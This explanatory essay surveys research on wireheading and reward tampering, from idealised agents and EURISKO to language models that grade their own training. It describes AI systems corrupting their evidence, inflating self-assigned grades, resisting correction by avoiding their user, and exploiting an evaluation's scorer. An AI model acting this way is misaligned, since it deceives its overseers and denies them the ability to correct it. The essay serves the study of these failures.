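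An agent can wirehead in two ways, by corrupting the evidence its reward rule relies on or by rewriting the rule. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The car's rule still rewards arriving but gets false information. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess program whose text interface accepts a command that sets its reward to 1 whatever happens on the board. After that command, the program still gets accurate information about the game, but its reward no longer depends on it.

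A profitable loop such as ME's walk to the plaza involves neither, because the agent earns exactly the reward the rule specifies. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking and explain why designers need the distinction. A better rule can remove a loop, but it can't stop an agent that controls the measurement, so the designer has to keep the agent from getting that control.

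### A box between the agent and the world

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, used an imaginary device called the delusion box to study which agents would corrupt their own evidence. Everything an agent observes passes through the box, which runs a program the agent can rewrite. At first, the program passes everything on unchanged. The agents are idealised planners modelled on a theoretical agent called AIXI, and no real computer could run them.

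| Agent | What it earns reward for | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal between 0 and 1 in its observations | Sets the signal to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible worlds | Doesn't use it consistently |

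The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to having a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box brings at least p per step on average. Leaving it alone brings at most pr̄ + (1 − p), even if a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

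p > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, but if it earns 0.9, the agent may not switch until it is about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves to the world because they have to replace what they see. The reward-seeking agent only has to change one number, so it can keep watching the world. This matters if something in the world could alter or delete its program. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which any damage turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. The undamaged agent always gets 1, so its best behaviour is to stay undamaged, the same as for an agent whose only aim is to survive. They argue that this holds more generally but don't prove it.

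A real program took a similar shortcut in the early 1980s. EURISKO, built by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, invented rules of thumb. According to the journalist George Johnson, each of its concepts had a slot for its worth, with a maximum of 1000, and another for its creator. When EURISKO was designing fleets for a war game, for example, it found that armour easily stopped energy guns and eventually lowered the guns' worth from 500 to 100. Lenat reported that one of the first rules EURISKO invented soon reached a worth of 999. He couldn't see why until he noticed that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

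The rule falsified the record that EURISKO used to calculate worth but left the calculation itself unchanged, as in the example of the car with the faulty GPS. No part of EURISKO had to plan this. The program generated many rules and favoured those with a high worth, which was enough to promote one that was falsely credited with the others' work.

### Three ways to judge a new rule

An agent deciding whether to rewrite its reward rule must use some rule to judge the change. Everitt and colleagues (2016) compare three types of agent. Let u_now be the agent's present rule, u_k the rule it will have at step k, and γ the discount factor.

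- A hedonistic agent maximises the expected sum of γᵏu_k. It judges each future step by the rule it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent maximises the expected sum of γᵏu_now, and assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, even if it changes its rule.
- A realistic agent also maximises the expected sum of γᵏu_now, but predicts how a new rule would change what it does later.

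Suppose an agent earns 6 points for each question it answers and has time to answer three more. It can also rewrite its reward rule, without losing points or time, so that it earns 10 points per step whatever it does. After that it would have no reason to answer anything, and we can assume it would sit idle.

| Agent | Expected total if it keeps the rule | Expected total if it rewrites the rule | Choice |
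|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 3 × 6 = 18 | 3 × 10 = 30 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 3 × 6 = 18 | 3 × 6 = 18 | Either |
| Realistic | 3 × 6 = 18 | 3 × 0 = 0 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent counts the 10 points because it will have the new rule when it receives them. The realistic agent foresees three unanswered questions, which are worth nothing to it now. The ignorant agent expects to go on answering questions either way, so it is indifferent, and a trivial advantage can decide its choice. If pressing the switch earned it a single point under its present rule, it would expect 19 points and get 1.

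Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. They limit the reward per step to between 0 and 1, so no agent can expect a total discounted reward above 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. A hedonistic agent can reach this maximum by adopting a rule that always returns 1. An ignorant agent may or may not change itself, and if it does, it may do damage it didn't foresee. A realistic agent that starts with the best plan under its original rule will make only changes that leave its behaviour just as good by that rule, such as rewriting its code to run faster. They assume the agent can make any change at any time, so the proof also covers agents with fewer opportunities to change themselves.

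Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly true by definition, since they measure performance by the original rule, which is also what the agent maximises. The result is still useful because it shows that a designer doesn't have to write a penalty for every harmful kind of self-modification. But the design protects only the reward rule. A realistic chess program would not set its reward to 1 by command, yet it might still alter the program that reports the state of the board so that it always appeared to be winning.

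### If ME could raise its own happiness

ME has no action that changes how much reward it gets for other actions, but adding one operator would give it one. In Liu and Schubert's Colorballs test, each walk earns the agent points equal to its "degree of happiness". Suppose its happiness is 5, and we add an action that earns no points itself but raises happiness by 60. Suppose also that the agent looks three actions ahead, as it did in the real test, and that no ball is within reach.

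| Happiness now | Three walks | Raise happiness, then walk twice | Raise happiness twice, then walk once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 130 | 125 |
| 65 | 195 | 250 | 185 |
| 125 | 375 | 370 | 245 |

The agent would raise its happiness twice and then walk. At a happiness of 125, each walk earns more than the 100 points for picking up a ball or putting it down on its target. The agent would therefore wander indefinitely, ignoring even a ball next to it, and its net utility would look excellent. With a boost of 10 instead of 60, it would stop at a happiness of 25 and still deliver balls. Looking further ahead would make the problem worse, because the agent would count more walks at the higher rate and have more reason to keep raising its happiness.

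The branching limit might prevent this by accident. The agent considered only four actions at each level, and on an open square it can walk in four directions. If the program picks those four actions by immediate reward, it would leave out the new action except at the edge of the grid or beside an obstacle.

This agent is hedonistic because its search values each simulated walk at the happiness it would have by then. It would behave differently if the designer stored the same number in the walk operator instead of in the state description. As published, ME's search can simulate changes to facts but not to the values of its operators, so it would count every future walk at 5 points and find no benefit in raising that number. It would be ignorant because it wouldn't foresee that its later searches would use the new number, and so it might raise the value of walking for some unrelated gain.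 To be realistic, ME would have to predict what its later searches would choose.

The advice to judge the future by the present rule is also ambiguous in this example. If the present rule is that a walk earns as many points as the agent's happiness at the time, raising its happiness is a legitimate way to earn more. If the rule is that a walk earns 5 points, raising happiness wastes an action. The formula doesn't show which reading is right, because that depends on what the designers meant by happiness. Raising it is no more suspect than eating when hungry if they thought of happiness as something good for the agent, but it defeats their purpose if they only wanted to keep the agent moving.

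### Protecting the evidence

Judging by the present rule doesn't protect against false evidence, so a designer also needs a way to protect the evidence. Ring and Orseau's result suggests rewarding knowledge. The knowledge-seeking agent wrote the box's program itself, so it can learn little from the box's output, but it can still learn from the world outside. Ring and Orseau think it is the only one of their four agents that behaves as designed.

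However, this agent could mistake a screen of random noise for an endless supply of knowledge. Ring and Orseau treat each possible world as a program whose output depends only on the agent's actions, so every random bit appears to rule out about half of the remaining worlds. The agent also has no reason to deliver a parcel or answer a question unless it would learn something by doing so. A designer who added a reward for such work would have to protect the evidence for that reward as well.

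Another approach is to compute reward from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that this is the natural way to avoid wireheading. For example, an agent that earns points for diamonds in a storeroom might tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The pictures would earn points if the reward depended on what the camera shows, but not if it depended on where the agent believes the diamonds are, because the agent knows that it put the pictures there.

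This works only if the agent's model is accurate. Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself. This seems right for large errors, but a small one would be enough to make reward unreliable. An agent could understand its surroundings well in general and still be wrong about the one fact that determines its reward.

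Everitt and colleagues (2019) add that the reward rule must be able to read the agent's beliefs. One version of the agent's model might represent 90% confidence that the diamonds are in the storeroom as (0.9, 0.1), while a later version represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A rule written for the first version would reward the opposite of what the designer wanted if applied to the second. The agent therefore has to leave both its model and its reward rule alone, or change them together.

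### When the present rule is wrong

A realistic agent protects its rule whether or not the rule is good. In the example with three questions, suppose the designers decide the agent should do something else, which would earn nothing under its old rule. By that rule, the agent would lose 18 points if it were corrected, so it would accept any smaller loss to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues raised this problem in 2016, along with a related one. If a realistic agent is supposed to improve its rule as it learns what people want, it will prefer to stop learning, because it judges each improvement by its current rule.

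The 2019 paper explores the problem in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's rule at first rewards rocks. The user corrects the rule if the agent walks over the user's square. On other squares, the agent can switch the values of rocks and diamonds itself.

| How the agent chooses | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both |
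| Judges by its present rule and foresees the effect of a change | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges by its present rule and ignores the effect of a change | Neither avoids the user nor switches the values, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about the true objective | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The agent that ignores the effect of changes is the ignorant agent of 2016. It might damage itself because it sees no difference between keeping its rule and losing it. For the same reason, it doesn't resist when someone else corrects the rule. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the rule from accidents or to let the user change it.

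That agent ends up collecting diamonds only because it happens to meet the user. If the user's square were out of its way, it would have no reason to go there and would carry on collecting rocks. An agent that is uncertain about its objective does have a reason. Suppose the right objects are worth 10 points, the wrong ones lose 10, and visiting the user to find out which is which takes 1 point. If the agent's best guess has a probability p of being right, acting on it without asking is worth

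10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

while asking is worth 9. The agent should therefore ask if p is below 0.95. At even odds, asking is 9 points better than guessing.

The method can fail when the agent is confident but wrong. In the same example, an agent that is 99% sure expects 9.8 points without asking, so it won't visit the user. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may also ignore a correction that it judges uninformative. The agent can't use its rewards to learn how to interpret corrections, because it never observes the true objective, so the designer has to specify how the user's behaviour reflects what the user wants. A mistake there can make the agent trust the wrong evidence. An agent that is too eager to learn what the user wants might also use methods the user would hate, such as forceful interrogation.

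Another version avoids specifying how to interpret the user. The agent follows the rule the user would have ended up giving it if it had behaved in some fixed, harmless way, such as walking to the user and staying there. It gains nothing by manipulating the user now, because that can't change what would have happened in the hypothetical case. But it may ignore a correction that the user makes only because of what it actually did.

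Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uncertainty with indifference. The agent would learn the objective from its user but ignore the effects of any change to the learning process, so it would have no reason to stop the user from replacing that process if it went wrong. This combination seems the most promising of their designs, although it still depends on assumptions that may fail outside a grid. One assumption is that nobody else can see the agent's reward rule. If others could see it, the agent might change the rule to convince them that it would cooperate.

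More recent work sometimes overstates the danger. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites both papers by Everitt and colleagues and says that an agent has a "formally derived" incentive to modify any human enforcement process that stands between it and its goal. But the 2019 paper claims only that some agents *may* have such an incentive, and explains that its diagrams can rule out an incentive but can never establish one. In the grid world, avoiding the user is the agent's best strategy, but this doesn't show that every agent with a goal will resist.

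### Whether trained agents aim at reward

The arguments so far concern agents that search for the actions with the most reward, which many trained systems don't do. In policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, a network acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make similar actions more likely in similar situations. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this process needn't produce a system that cares about reward.

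His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot hasn't been thinking about the button, so training doesn't strengthen any tendency to seek it. Later, the robot may learn enough to realise that it could press the button itself. By then, it has come to value getting rubbish into bins, and it chooses its actions accordingly. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button again and do less tidying, so it decides not to press it.

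Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that like red objects. Evolution likewise selected animals for reproductive success without making that their conscious aim. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the most reward, but only under conditions that Turner thinks real agents won't meet, such as trying every action at least once, which would soon kill them.

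Turner's robot judges the future by what it values now, so it leaves the button alone, just as a realistic agent keeps its rule. In a footnote, Turner quotes Quintin Pope, who thinks such a system would probably want control of the button so that nobody could change its values in a way it didn't endorse. If so, a robot that had learned the wrong values would have a reason to stop its trainer from correcting them.

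Turner later clarified that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead but doesn't think it resembles any real trained system. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts Turner's claims as true and important but would state them more narrowly.

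Much of this disagreement arises because people have different systems in mind. A planner that adds up predicted reward and picks the largest total aims at reward. ME is such a planner, so Turner's argument is no reason to expect that it won't tamper with its happiness. Language models are harder to classify. They are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, and Turner wrote that he hadn't yet analysed that case. He also wrote that the most direct way for a system to become a reward-seeker is for training to strengthen thoughts about reward that it already has. A language model might have such thoughts when reinforcement learning begins, though the robot in his example did not.

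A button can also ruin training without producing an agent that maximises reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simulated agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. He used PPO, one of the policy-gradient algorithms that Turner names. The agents also had three needs, to see new views, pick things up and open doors, and earned reward for reducing them, much as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

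These agents had little to gain from the button. Each need started at 0.5, and the drive was the sum of their squares, so an agent could earn at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 from its needs in an episode, however often it pressed. Reaching the goal in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solutions, earned about 0.98. On all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more in total than any agent could get without reaching it. The best routes he found with the button used it once or twice and still reached the goal.

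The trained agents did much worse. Only 2 of 80 runs with the button learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a similar task with a key and a corridor, 0 of 20 runs learned with the button and 20 of 20 without it. In one set of runs, agents with no reward for their needs learned the task 11 times out of 20, so a signal that the agents could satisfy for themselves was worse than none. Metoyer calculated the best possible totals after the experiments and for an agent that sees the whole room, while the trained agents saw only a small area in front of them. The limited view can't explain the difference between runs with and without the button, because the agents had it in both.

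The agents with the button weren't skilled reward-seekers either. They still chose among their seven actions almost at random. If they pressed the button on one step in seven, that would be about 91 presses in a full 640-step episode. This fits Turner's claim that training needn't produce an agent that maximises reward, but it is hardly reassuring, because most of these agents never learned the task. Turner advised keeping the button away from a system until it can foresee what pressing it would do, whereas Metoyer's agents had it from the first step.

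Penalizing each button press also worked, but only when the penalty was large enough. In a simplified version of the task, a perfect planner would stop pressing the button once the penalty exceeded a threshold between 0.011 and 0.035 points per press, depending on how fast its needs grew. Only 3 of 20 trained agents learned the task with a penalty of 0.01, just below that range, while all of them learned it with a penalty of 0.1.

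## Language models that grade their own work

Metoyer's simulated agents could reset their own needs without doing their task. A language model has a similar opportunity if its grades for its own answers decide its reward in training. Developers still have a good reason to let it grade itself, because people can't supply a correct answer to every question and may not know one for the hardest questions.

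### Where the grade comes from

The most direct method is to ask the model to score its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this with Meta's Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The model writes several answers to an instruction and scores them, and training then makes it favour high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) gives a five-point scoring prompt for this kind of training. An answer gets one point for relevance and another for addressing a substantial part of the question, so a wrong answer can easily earn two points. It gets a third for answering the basic elements of the question in a useful way.

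After three rounds of training on its own grades, Llama 2 70B beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. Yuan and colleagues report that the model also became a better judge. But another language model compares the answers on this leaderboard, so the result mainly shows that the two models favor similar answers. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the method works poorly in mathematics.

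A second method rewards confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty, which is higher the further these probabilities are from being equal. If there are V possible tokens and token j has probability p_j, the self-certainty of one prediction is

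−(1/V) Σ_j log(V p_j)

and the reward is the average over all tokens in the answer. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would give 0.02, while 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.51. The correct answer to the question appears nowhere in the formula.

The third method rewards agreement. The model answers the same question many times, and an answer earns reward if it matches the most common one. (Researchers call this majority voting, although the winner may have less than half of the votes.)

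### One round of training by majority vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in this way. One round goes as follows.

1. The training program picks 16 questions, and the model writes 32 answers to each.
2. The program extracts the final result from each answer and treats the most common result as correct.
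3. An answer earns 1 if it has that result and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The program subtracts the average reward for the question from each answer's reward. It then adjusts the model so that answers with a positive difference become more likely and those with a negative difference less likely.
5. The adjusted model answers the next 16 questions, so the next vote is already a vote among different answers.

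*Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) gives an example where the correct answer is 13 but most of the model's answers are 4. Out of eight answers, for instance, five might be 4, two might be 13 and one might be 7.

| Result | Answers | Reward by vote | Minus average | Reward by true answer | Minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
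| 4 | 5 | 1 | +0.375 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 13 | 2 | 0 | −0.625 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.25 |

The vote makes the wrong result more likely and the right one less likely. If this continues until all eight answers are 4, each earns the full reward of 1. The average is then also 1, so each reward's difference from the average is zero and the question no longer affects the model.

Training on true answers would have no effect at this point either, since all eight answers would get 0. But once one answer in eight is 13 again, training on true answers gives it 1 − 0.125 = +0.875, which strongly reinforces the correct answer, while the vote gives it 0 − 0.875 = −0.875. The vote also hides the problem, because the training record shows a perfect score.

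He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how quickly the most common result can take over. Let p be its probability now, and let β be the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The furthest one round can take it is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In the example, p starts at 5/8, or 62.5%. With β = 1, it could rise to 82%, 92% and 97% in three rounds, though real training moves p only part of the way each round. He and colleagues prove that the probability of a result, whether 4 or 13, approaches 1 if that result keeps winning the vote and every update makes it more likely.

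### What the early gains consist of

Self-graded training works surprisingly well at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained on three sets of math problems and tested the model on three others. At its best, training by vote roughly doubled the model's accuracy, and on two of the three training sets it did about as well as training on true answers.

Zhao and colleagues compared several rewards on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, with 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems each version solved.

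| Test | Before training | True answers | Majority vote | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

Rewarding a model for its confidence worked slightly less well in mathematics than rewarding it for correct answers, although the paper claims the two match. The confidence-trained model solved 12 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH500. It did clearly better on the programming tests, which none of these versions had trained for.

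Some of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. A test normally gives credit only for answers that are both right and in the required format. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with a confidence reward and checked each answer's correctness and format separately.

| Training steps | Right, required format | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
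|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

In the first 20 steps, the model gained 28 creditable answers out of 500 because it learned to present its results properly, but the number of right answers fell by 2. After another 20 steps, it had become worse at the mathematics itself. Zhang and colleagues overstate that decline by giving the last total as 235, which is the number of wrong answers. Their own counts add up to 261.

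They also found that the model used fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "because" as training went on. They think this helped at first, because the model stopped going back and forth and reached a result within the length limit, but later hurt, because it stopped reconsidering its first idea. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little, which makes sense if much of the benefit comes from learning to follow the format.

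### Why wrong votes can do little harm

Voting can also correct wrong results on problems outside the training set, so better formatting doesn't explain everything. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps. Before training, the model's most common result was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. Afterwards it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would change by chance if the answers were resampled.

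They attribute this to training in batches. The program adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions and applies the sum to the same parameters, so the model doesn't learn each question separately. With batches of a practical size, a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote on one question therefore matters little, unless wrong votes on many questions all push the model the same way.

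Suppose the majority answer is wrong for 64 questions in a batch, and each of these questions adds an error of length 1 to the total adjustment. The sum of the errors has a length of about √64 = 8 if they point in unrelated directions, but 64 if they all point the same way. The useful part of the adjustment points in a common direction, so in a large batch it outgrows unrelated errors.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated how closely the direction of the model's adjustment under different rewards would match its direction under true answers. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the model would move away from the true answers. The estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

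| Reward | Wrong rewards | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers with random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True answers with more errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

In the last two rows, the reward marks the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The third row has as many errors as the second, where the errors are random, but its errors consistently favor short answers, so the model learns to be brief.

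Training on true answers still produced a better model than training by vote. Before training, a vote among 64 answers was right on 74.7% of the MATH-500 problems. Training by vote raised this to 77.2%, and training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. The gap was much smaller for single answers, where accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with training by vote and 26.2 with training on true answers. Training by vote mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answers it could already reach by consensus. The training runs were also short, and Wilson and colleagues didn't analyse what happened after step 15, when the model's behaviour began to change sharply.

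### Reward up, accuracy down

Accuracy often falls in longer runs. On the hardest of their three training sets, with 17,398 problems, Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak after 400 to 600 steps and then fall, while training on true answers kept improving the model. As accuracy collapsed, the reward suddenly jumped because the model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers to a question agree.

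*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder case. A model trained by vote reasoned correctly through a problem and then answered "0", which was wrong but likely to match its other answers. This kind of mistake would be dangerous under Wilson and colleagues' explanation, because if a model starts to answer "0" to many questions, its errors no longer point in unrelated directions and a larger batch won't cancel them.

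He and colleagues tested five self-derived rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All five improved the model at first and made it worse later, and even under the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How it failed depended on the reward. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and twenty have 0.12. The model therefore learned to write very short answers. Two other rewards averaged the model's certainty over all its tokens, and the model raised that average by repeating itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

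He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but their experiments include exceptions. The model collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems, but stayed stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128. It also improved on other tests after training on 32 problems chosen because its most common answer to them was nearly always wrong. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that training on a small set stops by itself once the model always gives the same answer to each question, because every difference from the average is then zero, as in the example with eight 4s. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers still differ, and the easiest way to make them all the same may be to ignore the question.

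Models with more mathematical training also last longer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), all models failed in long training except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which remained stable with majority voting on mathematics. With a confidence reward, even that model collapsed after about 200 steps. The evidence suggests that collapse is likely when a model trains for a long time on many questions it can't yet answer reliably, but it doesn't show that collapse is inevitable. Shafayat and colleagues delayed collapse by using only the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without true answers by how strongly the model's answers agreed.

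Another possible remedy is to stop the grader from changing along with the model. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question and trained on the stored results, which kept training stable. But when Zhao and colleagues had an unchanged copy of the original model score each answer for confidence, accuracy collapsed. After about 100 steps, the model learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the model.

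The difference is probably in what the model can influence. Nothing it writes can change a stored result, but a scorer that reads the whole answer will also give credit for irrelevant text. However, Wilson and colleagues found that stored votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but moved the model much less toward the true answers.

### Grades that pay and grades that don't

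*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests what happens when a model states a grade for its own work, rather than being graded through votes or confidence measures. Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise news articles, do single-digit arithmetic and classify film reviews as positive or negative. In one version, the model gave an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded its answer, but the reward depended only on an outside measure of the answer. A third version had no self-grade.

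When Llama's grades for its own summaries were used as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an outside reward and no self-grade, its accuracy was about 0.20. This is a simple case of wireheading, but a model can also inflate its grades while still doing the task. Mistral overrated its arithmetic answers but still got 75% of them right.

Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, the task where quality is hardest to judge, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on reward. On arithmetic and film reviews, grades that had no effect on reward were barely inflated or even too low.

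The 0.55 figure probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence. Africa and Ting score summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model could grade it fairly and still appear to overrate it. Comparing 0.92 with 0.55 is more informative, because both figures use the same measure. The comparison suggests that basing the model's reward on its own grade widened the gap between grade and score by 0.37, partly because the summaries got worse.

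Training also had some effect on the unrewarded grades, because the program adjusted the words of the grade together with those of the answer. A grade that happened to accompany a good answer therefore became more likely. A cleaner test would have left the grade out of the adjustment. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate an unrewarded grade for other reasons, such as a prediction that the grade will affect whether people use the model.

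### What outside checks leave open

The surest way to stop a model from inflating its reward is to have something else compute it. This takes little computation for some tasks, because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In an example from He and colleagues, an integral may be hard to find but is easy to check numerically at a few points. A proof checker such as Lean can verify in seconds a proof that took a mathematician years to find. A computer can also run a program against a set of tests, as *Absolute Zero* does with tasks the model invents.

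A proof checker verifies that a proof is valid for the statement it receives, but not that the statement means the same as the original question. If somebody translates a problem into formal language and accidentally assumes that a number is both even and odd, any conclusion follows, and the checker will correctly accept a proof of it. This matters for systems such as AlphaProof, which trained on millions of problems that a program had translated.

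Tests reveal mistakes only on the inputs they include. For example, a program that should return the absolute value of a number but returns the number unchanged passes every test that uses positive numbers. He and colleagues argue that such checks stay equally reliable as models improve. The computer does run the tests just as reliably, but a stronger model may also be better at finding incorrect programs that pass them.

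Held-out answers, which the model never trains on, can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their largest training set, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its peak then. These few answers were therefore enough to detect the collapse, though they couldn't correct the wrong votes before it. Held-out answers also usually check only the final result, so a correct result reached by faulty reasoning still counts as correct.

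When a model grades its own answers, the check isn't external, even if the task is easy to check. He and colleagues present an experiment with this kind of grading as a step towards external rewards. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge whether their own expression did so. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the models began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A model that already followed instructions well improved from about 60% to over 80%. These results were better than those for a confidence reward in the same study, but the model was grading itself on arithmetic that it could do reliably. Of the two models without instruction training, the smaller succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts.

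### Exploiting a score that others set

A model that passes a test with a faulty program isn't grading itself, because somebody else wrote the test and decides what counts as a pass. The same is true of agents that interfere with an evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents behind July's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.
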